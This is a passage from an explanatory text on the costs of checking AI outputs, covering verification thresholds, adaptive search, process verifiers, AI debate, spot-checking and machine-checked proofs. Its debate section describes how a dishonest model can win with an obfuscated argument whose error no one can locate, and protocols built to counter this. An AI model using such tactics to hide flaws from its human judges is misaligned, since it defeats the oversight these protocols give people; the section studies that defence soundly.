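Someone who needs many outputs of the same kind could instead spend checks once, on training a generator that rarely fails, and then use its outputs unchecked. Training pays for itself after this many outputs:

break-even number = (training checks × price of a check) / (cost per verified output − price of a trained generator's output)

For example, suppose generating an output takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 100. One output in ten gets a high proxy score, and half of these are valid, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Overall, 6.8 percent of outputs are valid, so checking everything takes 101/0.068, or about 1,485 units per verified output. In the earlier example with a million models, the improper algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues needed about 138,000 checks to bring invalidity down to 1 percent. Certifying the result takes another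 299 checks, for a total of about 13.8 million units. Each later output takes 1 unit instead of about 1,485, so training breaks even at about 9,300 outputs.

If half of the outputs are valid and validity follows a simple rule, Rittler and Chaudhuri's learned filter needs only about 15,400 checks. But checking everything also takes less work in that case, at 202 units of work per verified output, so the break-even number only falls to about 7,850. For a proper learner that needs exponentially many checks, the break-even number may be too large to reach in practice.

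Checking yields verified outputs, whereas up to 1 percent of the trained generator's outputs are invalid, and the user can't tell which. In the first example, if one invalid output does more than 148,400 in damage, the expected damage per output exceeds the saving, so training never recovers its cost. A user who keeps checking after training pays about 102 per verified output and breaks even at about 10,000 outputs.

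Developers also train on checked outputs without any such guarantee. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), for example, a code model is trained on its own programs that pass a test. In experiments with the Godot game engine, a strict test admitted 73 of 888 candidates and a loose one admitted 887, though each test took one run of the engine. The strict test therefore requires about 12 times as many candidates to yield the same number of training examples. The extra generation was still worthwhile, because one round of training gained 5 percentage points from the stricter test, compared with 2.2 points from using a model with 14 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. In a separate experiment on programming problems, generating more candidates did not make up for a looser test.

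### The threshold for checking an output

Checking every output ignores the proxy score. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) work out the best way to use that score. At each step the user can draw a new output and see its score, or check any output drawn so far. The user can stop only when a check shows that an output is valid. Let h(r) be the probability that an output with score r is valid, and suppose for now that the user knows h and how common each score is.

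Let J be the lowest possible expected cost of finding a valid output from scratch. If the user discards an output, the expected remaining cost is J, because the earlier draws make no difference to what comes next. If the user checks it, there is a probability h(r) of avoiding that cost. The check is therefore worth its price when h(r) × J is greater than the price of a check, which means when h(r) is above the threshold

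τ = price of a check / J

The cost of the search, J, is the cost of one check divided by the threshold τ. At a threshold of 50 percent, the search costs as much as two checks, and at 10 percent it costs as much as ten.

To find τ, consider what a new output is worth before the user has seen its score. Its only value is the chance that it will be worth checking. Under the best policy, that value must on average equal the price of an output:

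price of a check × average of max(h(r) − τ, 0) = τ × price of an output

As τ rises, the left side never increases and the right side always increases, so only one value of τ works. In the example, if τ is between 2 and 50 percent, only the high scorers contribute to the average. The equation becomes 100 × 0.1 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, which gives τ = 5/11, or about 45 percent. The user should check high scorers, which pass half the time, and discard the rest. The expected cost is 100/(5/11) = 220.

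| Policy | Outputs | Checks | Cost when a check costs 100 | Cost when a check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 14.7 | 14.7 | 1,485 | 16.2 |
| Check only high scorers | 20 | 2 | 220 | 20.2 |
| Check with a perfect score | 14.7 | 1 | 115 | 14.8 |

Using the score takes five more outputs but saves almost 13 checks. Even a perfect score would cut the cost only to about 115, since the user would still need one check. The proxy also makes training less attractive, because reducing the cost of a verified output from 1,485 to 220 raises the break-even number from about 9,300 to about 63,000.

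If a check costs only a tenth as much as an output, checking everything is best. The threshold falls to 0.6 percent, and even the low scorers pass more often than that. Replacing a discarded output would cost ten times as much as checking it. In this example, checking everything remains best until a check costs about 42 percent as much as an output. A score also saves less when most outputs are valid. In First Proof, even a perfect score would reduce the cost of a verified proof only from $1,377 to about $965.

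Dughmi and colleagues prove that saving outputs for later doesn't help a user who knows h. The user can always generate another output with the same effort, so one that isn't worth checking now won't become worth checking later. Their result assumes that every check takes the same effort, but the effort of checking a mathematical proof often varies. When it does, the same reasoning suggests comparing h(r) × J with the effort of the particular check. If J is 220, a long proof that takes 200 units of effort to check would need a 91 percent chance of being valid to be worth checking, and a short one that takes 20 would need a 9 percent chance.

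There is only one threshold because the user requires a verified output. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) let the user accept some outputs without a full check, which adds a second threshold. Suppose a check costs $100, using an invalid output costs $2,000 and rejecting a valid one costs $500. If the proxy's probabilities are calibrated, the user should accept an output rated above 95 percent, reject one rated below 20 percent and check anything in between. A proxy saves many checks only if most of its ratings fall outside that range. Calibration alone is not enough, because a proxy that rates every output at the average pass rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which outputs to check.

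Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that does not need calibrated scores. It adjusts both thresholds as the results of checks arrive, and sends a few random outputs from outside the middle band to be checked, because mistakes there would otherwise never be found. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the choice to several cheap verifiers with different prices.

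### Searching without knowing the pass rates

A user facing a new theorem has no table of pass rates for it. Dughmi and colleagues' adaptive algorithm, ADAP, needs only the prices and a score that ranks outputs. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of outputs, score them and add them to a pool.
2. Rank all the unchecked outputs in the pool by score.
3. Check them from the top down, stopping if one passes or when the round's allowance of checks runs out.
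4. If none has passed, double the budget and go back to step 1.

The right mix of outputs and checks is unknown, so each round covers several possible mixes. ADAP starts with the combinations in which both numbers are powers of two, there are at least as many outputs as checks, and the total cost fits the round's budget. The round then has twice the largest number of outputs in any of these combinations, and up to six times the largest number of checks in any of them. When an output costs 1 and a check costs 100, the first round has 32 outputs and up to six checks, the second has 256 and 12, and the third has 512 and 24.

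In the running example, about three of the first 32 outputs have high scores, and the first round succeeds about 82 percent of the time. The whole search costs about 355 on average, 1.6 times the 220 it would cost a user who knew the pass rates.

Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the best possible, whatever the score distribution and pass rates. The proof compares ADAP with the best threshold policy. Rounding that policy's numbers to powers of two can raise its expected cost by a factor of up to four. A round can cost up to 16 times the bottom of its budget range, and all the rounds before the right one together cost less than the right round's maximum. Once ADAP reaches the right scale, it fails in that round at most 16 percent of the time and in the next at most 2 percent, so later rounds add about 40 percent of that maximum. All the rounds together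 therefore cost at most about 2.4 times the maximum, and multiplying 4 × 16 × 2.4 gives about 154.

This guarantee is weak for any particular search. Every policy has to draw at least 1/p outputs on average, so the cost of checking every output is at most (1 + cost ratio) times the best possible. At a cost ratio of 100, that factor is 101, which is better than ADAP's 154 and requires no proxy. ADAP's factor stays the same however high the cost ratio is, so its guarantee is stronger only when the ratio is above 153. As the example suggests, the actual cost can also be far below the bound.

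The guarantee requires monotonicity, which means that outputs with higher scores are at least as likely to be valid as those with lower scores. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because ADAP uses only their order. But if wrong proofs look thorough, as they often did in First Proof, a proxy that gives thorough-looking proofs higher scores could break this assumption, and ADAP would then check the most polished wrong proofs first.

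### The price of uninformative scores

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common scores, and only outputs with one particular score are valid. A user who knows which score it is draws 1,000 outputs on average and makes one check, which together take as much effort as 1,100 draws. A user who doesn't know has to try the scores one by one. That takes about 500 checks on average, and the checks alone take as much effort as about 50,000 draws, or 45 times the first user's total.

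The centered star number measures how hard it can be to find a valid output in cases like this. It is the size of the largest group of scores in which any one could be the only valid score, meaning that for each score, the class contains a rule that accepts it and rejects the rest of the group. In the example, the number is 1,000. The difficulty here comes from rules that each accept a single item in the group, unlike the earlier problem of one bad item among a million, where it came from rules that each reject a single item.

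Dughmi and colleagues first consider rules under which each score is either always valid or always invalid, and they assume that the class includes the rule that rejects everything. They prove that for any search method, some case costs at least

¼ × min(centered star number, cost ratio)

times as much as it would cost a user who knew the rule. With no structure in the scores, the star number is infinite and the penalty for ignorance grows in proportion to the cost ratio. It can't grow faster than that, because the user can always fall back on checking everything.

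When checks cost at least as much as outputs, another algorithm keeps the penalty to at most six times the same minimum. If a higher score never makes a valid output invalid, the star number is 1, because any rule that accepts the lower of two scores also accepts the higher. At a cost ratio of 100, the algorithm then draws 100 outputs and checks only the one with the highest score. If that one is invalid, so are the other 99, and the user can discard the whole batch. In general, the number of checks needed to settle a batch is at most the star number, but choosing which outputs to check may take too much computation for complicated classes.

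Some scores for choosing among sampled outputs are barely better than taking a single sample. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested several ways of picking one of 32 sampled answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A single sample was right 20.9 percent of the time. Picking by a score based only on the answer's format raised this to 21.3 percent, while taking the most common answer raised it to 45.5 percent. A perfect verifier reached only 77.2 percent, because none of the 32 answers to the remaining questions was correct.

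Finding a valid output can be far easier than learning what makes outputs valid. In a construction by Dughmi and colleagues, one common item makes up half of all outputs and is valid whenever any item is, so checking it once ends the search. The other half is spread evenly over, say, 1,000 items that may each be valid or invalid. Learning to predict validity with a 10 percent error rate would take more than 300 checks, because checking one of the 1,000 items gives no information about the others.

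### Tests on mathematics and programming problems

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and on medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters wrote 512 answers to each problem, and separate reward models scored them. A check compared the final answer with the official one or ran the program on hidden tests. Each check counted as much as generating ten outputs.

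The main baseline uses the same budget for every problem, drawing a fixed number of outputs and then checking a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. A stronger baseline sorts the problems into ten classes by difficulty and gives each class its own budget. A third picks the smallest successful budget for each trial. Both stronger baselines rely on check results that a real user wouldn't have in advance, and so does the search for a fixed budget that never fails.

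| Policy | HMMT cost | HMMT success | LiveCodeBench cost | LiveCodeBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
| Fixed budget at about the same cost | 1,816 | 74% | 746 | 88% |
| Fixed budget that never fails | 5,330 | 100% | 4,102 | 100% |
| Ten difficulty classes | 934 | 100% | 473 | 100% |
| Best budget for each trial | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |

On HMMT, ADAP cost about a third as much as the fixed budget that never failed, and on LiveCodeBench it cost less than a fifth as much. A fixed budget large enough for the hardest problem spends far too much on the easy ones. ADAP still cost three to four times as much as the best budget for each trial, far below the factor of 154. It kept its advantage over a fixed budget when a check cost 1, 20 or 30 times as much as an output, and with two other generators on the mathematics problems.

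The 100 percent success rate is less impressive than it looks because ADAP continues until an answer passes, and the tests included only problems with at least one correct answer among the 512. That left 27 of 60 HMMT problems and 83 of 329 programming problems. On the others, ADAP would have kept going, so a real user would need a rule for when to stop.

The comparison also leaves out the policy of checking every output as it arrives, which could be competitive with ADAP on the HMMT problems. On those problems, the score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 60 percent of the time on average, and it did no better than chance on 30 percent of them. ADAP checked more than half of the answers it drew. The programming scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones 87 percent of the time on average, and ADAP's savings over fixed budgets were larger than on HMMT.

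Iyengar instead learns the budget from a pilot study. The method draws outputs for a set of practice tasks, typically 8 to 64 per task, labels each one right or wrong, and fits a model of how often the generator and the verifier succeed. It then chooses how many outputs to draw, from which generators, and how much checking to do. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot is cheap when an answer key or a test suite can label the outputs. At First Proof's prices, labelling eight proofs for each of 100 problems would cost about $768,000, so ADAP is a better fit when human checks are expensive.

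### Searching for many valid outputs

A system that looks for new theorems or molecules needs more than one success. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model such a system as a loop that generates candidates, checks them, keeps the ones that pass and retrains on them. If it checks every candidate, the number it can afford in a round is

budget / (price of an output + average price of a check)

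At the running example's prices, a budget of 10,000 covers 99 candidates. If 6.8 percent of them are valid and new, the round yields about 6.7 discoveries, and free generation would raise this only to 6.8. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the verification-dominated regime.

The model also accounts for repetition, which matters only to someone who needs more than one output. As the system finds the common valid outputs, more of its successes are repeats. Suppose the probability of the j-th most common valid output is proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. If the shares of valid and accepted outputs don't shrink towards zero, the number of outputs the system must generate to make D different discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 1.5, twice as many discoveries require about 2.8 times as many outputs, and ten times as many require about 32 times as many. The number of checks may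 grow more slowly, because nobody has to check an output again if it is recognisably the same as an earlier one.

Avestimehr and colleagues give no general formula for dividing a budget when the system checks only some of its candidates. They point out that the best split depends on how a candidate's chance of being valid changes with its rank. ADAP's monotonicity assumption provides just enough information about this relationship when the goal is to find one valid output.

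### Outputs that must pass several checks

Suppose a user needs proofs that are both correct and adequately cited, and that, as in First Proof, 70 percent of GPT-6 Astra's proofs are correct and 40 percent are adequately cited. A correctness check costs $960, a citation check costs $100, and the two kinds of failure are independent. Checking correctness first costs $960 per proof plus $100 for each of the 70 percent that pass, an average of $1,030. Checking citations first costs $100 per proof plus $960 for each of the 40 percent that pass, an average of $484, which is less than half as much for the same set of valid proofs.

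Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, study a harder version in which each check returns a noisy score. The user has a fixed set of candidates and one budget for all of them, and wants to certify as many as possible. A candidate qualifies if its average score on every criterion is above a pass mark. When the permitted risk δ of certifying any bad candidate is small, certifying a good one costs about

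ln(1/δ) × sum over all criteria of (2 × price of a check / gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the candidate's true average and the pass mark. Suppose one criterion costs 1 to check and another costs 25, and δ is 5 percent. A candidate with a gap of 0.4 on both costs about 970 to certify. If its gap on the expensive criterion is only 0.2, the cost rises to about 3,780. A budget of 4,000 could therefore certify four of the clear candidates or one of the doubtful ones.

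The best plan is to start with the good candidates that need the least checking to certify, but the user doesn't know the gaps in advance. Xue and colleagues' algorithm estimates the gaps as it goes. It focuses on a candidate that could still turn out to need the least checking, and checks the criterion on which that candidate has the least evidence relative to what it needs. They prove that as δ approaches zero, no reliable method can certify more candidates, except possibly at budgets exactly on the boundary for one more.

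In simulations with 12 candidates and four criteria, the algorithm certified more good candidates than methods that spread the budget evenly or ignored that some checks use more of it than others. It also did best on 100 school mathematics questions, where the criteria were whether an answer was readable, matched a second attempt by the same model, and matched the majority of five more attempts. Passing all three shows that the model is consistent, not that the answer is right. Xue and colleagues assume the candidates are given and do not address how to divide a budget between checking them and generating new ones.

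## Checking parts of an output instead of the whole

The tests and searches described so far use the oracle to check whether a finished item is valid. Sometimes checking part of an item is enough. A checker can stop a bad output before the generator finishes it, or judge only the step of a long argument that two models disagree about. For a formal proof, a person may need to read only the statement of the theorem, because a computer can check the rest.

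### Stopping a bad output early

A language model writes from left to right, so once it makes a mistake that later text can't fix, the rest of the output is wasted. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a process verifier, which checks whether an unfinished output can still be completed into a valid one. For LaTeX formulas, it would accept `{2+{x`, because two closing braces complete it, but reject `{2+x}}`, because nothing added later can fix the extra brace.

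Suppose a generator writes 20 random bits and the only valid string is 20 zeros. A user who checks only whole strings needs about a million checks on average (2^20). With a process verifier, the user can check each bit as it arrives and redraw rejected bits. Each bit takes two tries on average, so the whole string takes about 40 checks.

Botta and colleagues count calls to the generator, with one call per bit. Their totals are 21 million calls when checking whole strings and 40 when using a process verifier, which checks bit by bit. If checks are expensive, the number of checks also matters. Checking whole strings takes one check for every 20 calls, while checking bit by bit takes one for every call. The process verifier therefore cuts calls by a factor of about 524,000 but checks by a factor of only about 26,000.

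When a generator is good, checking its outputs part by part can take more checks than checking them whole. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten First Proof problems, so checking its finished proofs takes about 1.4 checks per correct proof. If a proof has 50 steps, checking it step by step takes at least 50 checks. Checking by step saves work only if each step takes less than about 1/35 as much work to check as the whole proof.

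A user can also check steps in blocks of several. Suppose an output has 1,000 steps, each correct 98 percent of the time, and the generator rewrites any block that fails the check.

| Steps per check | Average number of checks | Steps the checker examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 50 | 55 | 2,750 |
| 1,000 | 590 million | 590 billion |

If every check takes the same time, as when a program needs a minute to start regardless of input length, the best number of steps to check at once is about one divided by the error rate, or 50 steps at an error rate of 2%. Checking one step at a time requires the least reading if a person has to read every step.

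Checking whether a partial output can still be completed validly, as a process verifier does, can be harder than checking a finished one. Suppose an output is a selection of weights that must total exactly 1,000 kilograms. Anyone can add up a finished selection, but a process verifier has to determine whether the remaining weights can bring a partial selection to the exact total. Botta and colleagues prove that producing a valid selection is NP-hard. Anyone with a perfect process verifier could produce one by deciding on each weight in turn, so checking partial selections must be just as hard. Process verification works best when an error is visible as soon as it occurs, as with an extra brace or a false step in a proof.

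Botta and colleagues also give a lower bound for generation without a process verifier. In their construction, a string of 20 bits is valid if it has an even number of ones. The generator chooses the first 19 bits at random, then adds whichever bit makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret 19-bit beginning. It can therefore produce only one valid string. A wrong guess gives no information about the other beginnings, so the search may have to try all 524,288.

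A process verifier that checks only the rule about even numbers would not help here, because every prefix of up to 19 bits has a valid continuation. It would also need information about which continuations this generator can produce. The search would then take about 39 checks.

### What a yes-or-no process verifier distorts

Checking bit by bit also changes how often each valid output appears. Suppose a string of three random bits is valid if it contains at least one zero. The seven valid strings should be equally common, but the process verifier accepts every bit unless the first two are 11, in which case the third must be zero. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time, and each of the others appears an eighth of the time.

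The distortion can be much larger. Suppose half of a generator's outputs begin with A and half with B, and 90 percent of the A outputs are valid but only 1 percent of the B outputs are. Among valid outputs, about 1 percent should begin with B. A process verifier accepts both beginnings, because either can lead to a valid output, so half of the final outputs begin with B. This is harmless when the user needs only one valid output, but it raises the loss when the goal is to cover the true data.

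In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no answer with a value, here the probability that the generator will produce a valid output from that point. In the example, the values are 0.9 and 0.01, and choosing the first letter in proportion to them gives the correct shares. In practice, a developer has to train a model to estimate these values, and small errors in the estimates can add up over a long output.

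In one of their examples, outputs consist of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any output without a *c* is valid. The trained verifier scores partial outputs correctly, except that it overrates every one ending in *a*, say by 10 percent. The generator then writes *a* about 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Every output is still valid, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for outputs of 100 letters and 0.98 for outputs of 10,000.

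### Going back to repair mistakes

A trained verifier may also detect a mistake late. Botta and colleagues therefore let the generator erase its last few symbols when the verifier rejects the output so far, and replace them with the most likely ones. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets. They trained a very simple verifier on 792 strings that a program had labelled using the bracket rules, so nobody had to check them by hand.

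Ordinary sampling produced a valid string 33 percent of the time from prefixes that had previously led the model into error. Letting the model erase six symbols and try again, up to four times, raised this to 92 percent. On 10,000 new and unusual prefixes, erasing four symbols at a time reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200, or from 240 to 179 when the model was already avoiding its least likely symbols.

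The evidence from real code is weaker. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a language model for programming, write test cases for a simple Python function. With the settings that worked best for ordinary sampling, backtracking raised the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66.0 to 71.4 percent. But the first figure has a standard error of 4.2 points over five runs, so the difference could be due to chance. With an exact verifier, the share was still only 71.9 percent, which suggests that the generator had become the main limit.

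Rohatgi and colleagues prove that going back at random stops verifier errors from compounding. At each step, their algorithm does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it adds a symbol or erases the last one:

- The chance of adding a particular symbol is proportional to the generator's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer text.
- The chance of erasing is proportional to the estimated value of the current text.

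If the verifier overrates the beginning of an output, the algorithm enters it too often but also leaves it too often, and the two effects cancel. The finished outputs therefore approach the correct distribution even though the intermediate estimates are wrong. This requires the verifier to judge finished outputs exactly and its intermediate estimates to be off by at most a fixed factor. Without exact judgments of finished outputs, the distribution can't become fully correct, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors still don't grow with output length in the same way.

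A run on a text of H symbols takes on the order of H² steps and often ends on an unfinished text, so the basic version needs about H³ steps per finished output. For 100 symbols, that is about a million steps, ignoring constants, though a refinement reduces this to about 10,000. Each step uses the verifier's estimates for the current text and its possible continuations, so the verifier has to be a program. In the experiments, the benefits mostly required more computation.

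### Asking a person about one disputed step

Only people can judge some long outputs, such as a legal contract or a review of medical research. In AI debate, two models argue about such an output and a person judges only a small part of the dispute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat the person's judgment as an oracle and count the questions put to it.

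In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its work, and a second model names a step it considers wrong. A person checks only that step, whether the work has 50 steps or 50,000. The step will pass if all the work is correct, but if the work contains an error, the second model can point to it.

People may disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle give random answers. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first model searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws and analyses the rest. It excludes one study and predicts that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the second model objects, human raters look at that study. The first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

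This version needs a stability assumption. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most x on every question that people might be asked during the task, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × x, where K is a fixed number. A conclusion that requires a "yes" on each of 1,000 separate judgments is unstable. If the chance of each "yes" falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance of getting all 1,000 falls from 100 to 37 percent, so K must be above 630.

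The number of human answers grows in proportion to K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the proof relies on measuring the raters' agreement very precisely. About 290 ratings would be enough to estimate a share near 75 percent to within five percentage points, but the theorem would no longer apply.

The method requires written work in which people could check every step, given enough time. The models must also predict human judgments well, and one of them must both find and report the other's errors. People answer questions only during training. Once the system is in use, it accepts the first model's answer unless the second model objects, so users still depend on what the second model learned.

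### When nobody can find the error

Writing out every step may take too long, so other forms of debate let a model split its claim into smaller ones. The opponent picks a doubtful one, the first model splits it again, and this repeats until a person can check the remaining claim. A dishonest model can exploit this by producing an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that both models can detect but neither can locate.

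Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two secret primes, and the first model says the number is prime. The model divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Using a quick test, the opponent can find that the number is not prime, which means at least one of the four claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the opponent guesses, it will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that contains no factor, and lose.

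*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the opponent into an estimator, which gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The first model, the prover, must then pick a claim and label its estimate too high or too low.

If one of the four claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 75 percent chance of being true. The prover will then probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 25 percentage points too low. If the prover splits that claim into four in the same way, the error shrinks to about six points. The prover's reward is proportional to the errors it can identify, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw. In the last round, the protocol uses a human judgment instead of an estimate.

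Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably distinguish from the truth. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is about 4,000 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so each split must contain only a few claims.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of switching between true and false, the main claim has at most a chance ρ × ε of switching. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the main claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If the main claim instead required 30 separate findings all to be true, one mistake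 would overturn it, and ρ would be 30.

The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that instability doesn't help a dishonest prover win. Even a stable argument gives a weak training signal if it has many levels. With d levels, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

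### Spot-checking a single model

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They use a single model and assume the task is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments it uses is wrong.

Suppose a review uses 10,000 judgments about individual studies, and its conclusion would survive errors in up to 1 percent of them. The model predicts how people would answer each question, and a person checks a random sample of these predictions. If more than 1 percent are wrong, 299 checks will reveal an error at least 95 percent of the time, by the same formula as the zero-failure test. Otherwise, the errors don't affect the conclusion. The full protocol also requires the model to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. In the most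 efficient version, people answer on the order of 1/ε questions.

The robustness assumption excludes tasks in which a single detail matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions. A random sample would probably miss such a comma, but an honest opponent in a debate could point to it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model method of this kind can work for every task, because when a result depends on every answer, the checker must verify all of them.

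### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Two competing parties can also help someone choose a model. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), a learner wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors. The oracle gives the true answer for an input, and getting that answer may require an expensive experiment. In the paper's motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and testing a prediction means producing the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

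Suppose there are a million possible inputs with yes-or-no answers, and the models disagree on only 100 of them. Only those 100 matter for the choice, because the models make the same errors everywhere else. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about one of them. The learner gets help from two provers, at least one of which is honest:

1. The provers help the learner draw random inputs on which the models disagree.
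2. Each prover reports the true answer for every input in the sample.
3. If their reports differ, the learner tests one disputed input and then trusts the prover that was right about it.
4. The learner chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample.

Step 1 is the difficult part, since a dishonest prover could hide some of the disagreements. The learner asks one prover how many disagreements there are in the whole list and in each half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the other prover can point out which one. The learner then asks for the counts within that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a million inputs are narrowed down to one, and the learner can run both models on it to see who lied. To draw a random disagreement, the learner can pick a random number, such as 37, ask for the 37th disagreement on the list, and use the same procedure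 to confirm that 36 come before it.

For yes-or-no errors, Canetti and colleagues prove that the chosen model's loss is very likely to be at most 1 + ε times the better model's. When some errors are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε. In both cases the learner needs at most one experiment. With only one prover, the learner would have to test almost every input to get a comparable guarantee.

The provers still have to know the true answers for the sample, which contains about 100 inputs for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The method saves experiments overall only if the provers already have these results. They may also have to search every possible input for disagreements, which is feasible for a million inputs but not for the roughly 10^30 that 100 yes/no features allow. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this exponential running time, under standard assumptions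 about which problems are hard. The provers can be much faster in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known features.

### Leaving the proof to a computer

A formal proof checker can check every step, so it needs neither an honest opponent nor a stable argument. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense in a formal proof, because the checker will reject it and force the model to try again.

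The largest recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he wrote with Claude, on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it. By comparison, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

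The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof the next day. It had to answer four questions, which KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) traces to a blog post the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers.

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory |
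| Does the code compile? | Computers, in dozens of separate runs |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent comparison programs |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent proof checkers |

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

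Only the first question required mathematical judgment, and people had answered it before the proof existed. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as part of a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. KIberblick notes that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof.

### When the formal statement is not what people meant

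Alpöge also proved a more general hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but he used his own formal statements for it, so people had to check new wording. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything the release claims to prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that state the theorems and shows what would happen if parts of them were missing.

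In words, one of the statements is that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. The word "strictly" matters because some of the functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0, and including those would make the statement false.

A valid proof offers some protection against this kind of mistake, since a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false statement, but the statement could still be true and too weak. For example, if the condition had covered only zeros with real part greater than 1, the theorem would have been true and easy to prove, because there are no such zeros. Every checker would have accepted the proof, but mathematicians would have learned nothing new from it.

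A proof checker would likewise have accepted the technically correct answers to misread Erdős problems in Feng and colleagues' study if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. Machine checking therefore saves the most expert time when the statement is short and the proof is long, or when many people have already examined the statement for other purposes.

### Proving properties of software

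Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a partial solution from a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, using their existing tests as a starting point.

These were fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), software converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, another language for formal proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed and prepared fixes.

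A proof covers inputs that sampling would almost never reach. Even a billion random inputs without a crash can't rule out a rare failure. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that triggers the failure.

These proofs mainly show that the programs are free of memory errors, but a library without memory errors can still return wrong answers. In one case, OpenNET reports, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Such a proof requires a precise enough written description of the correct behaviour. The library proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, so they don't automatically apply to the same library compiled for another kind of chip.

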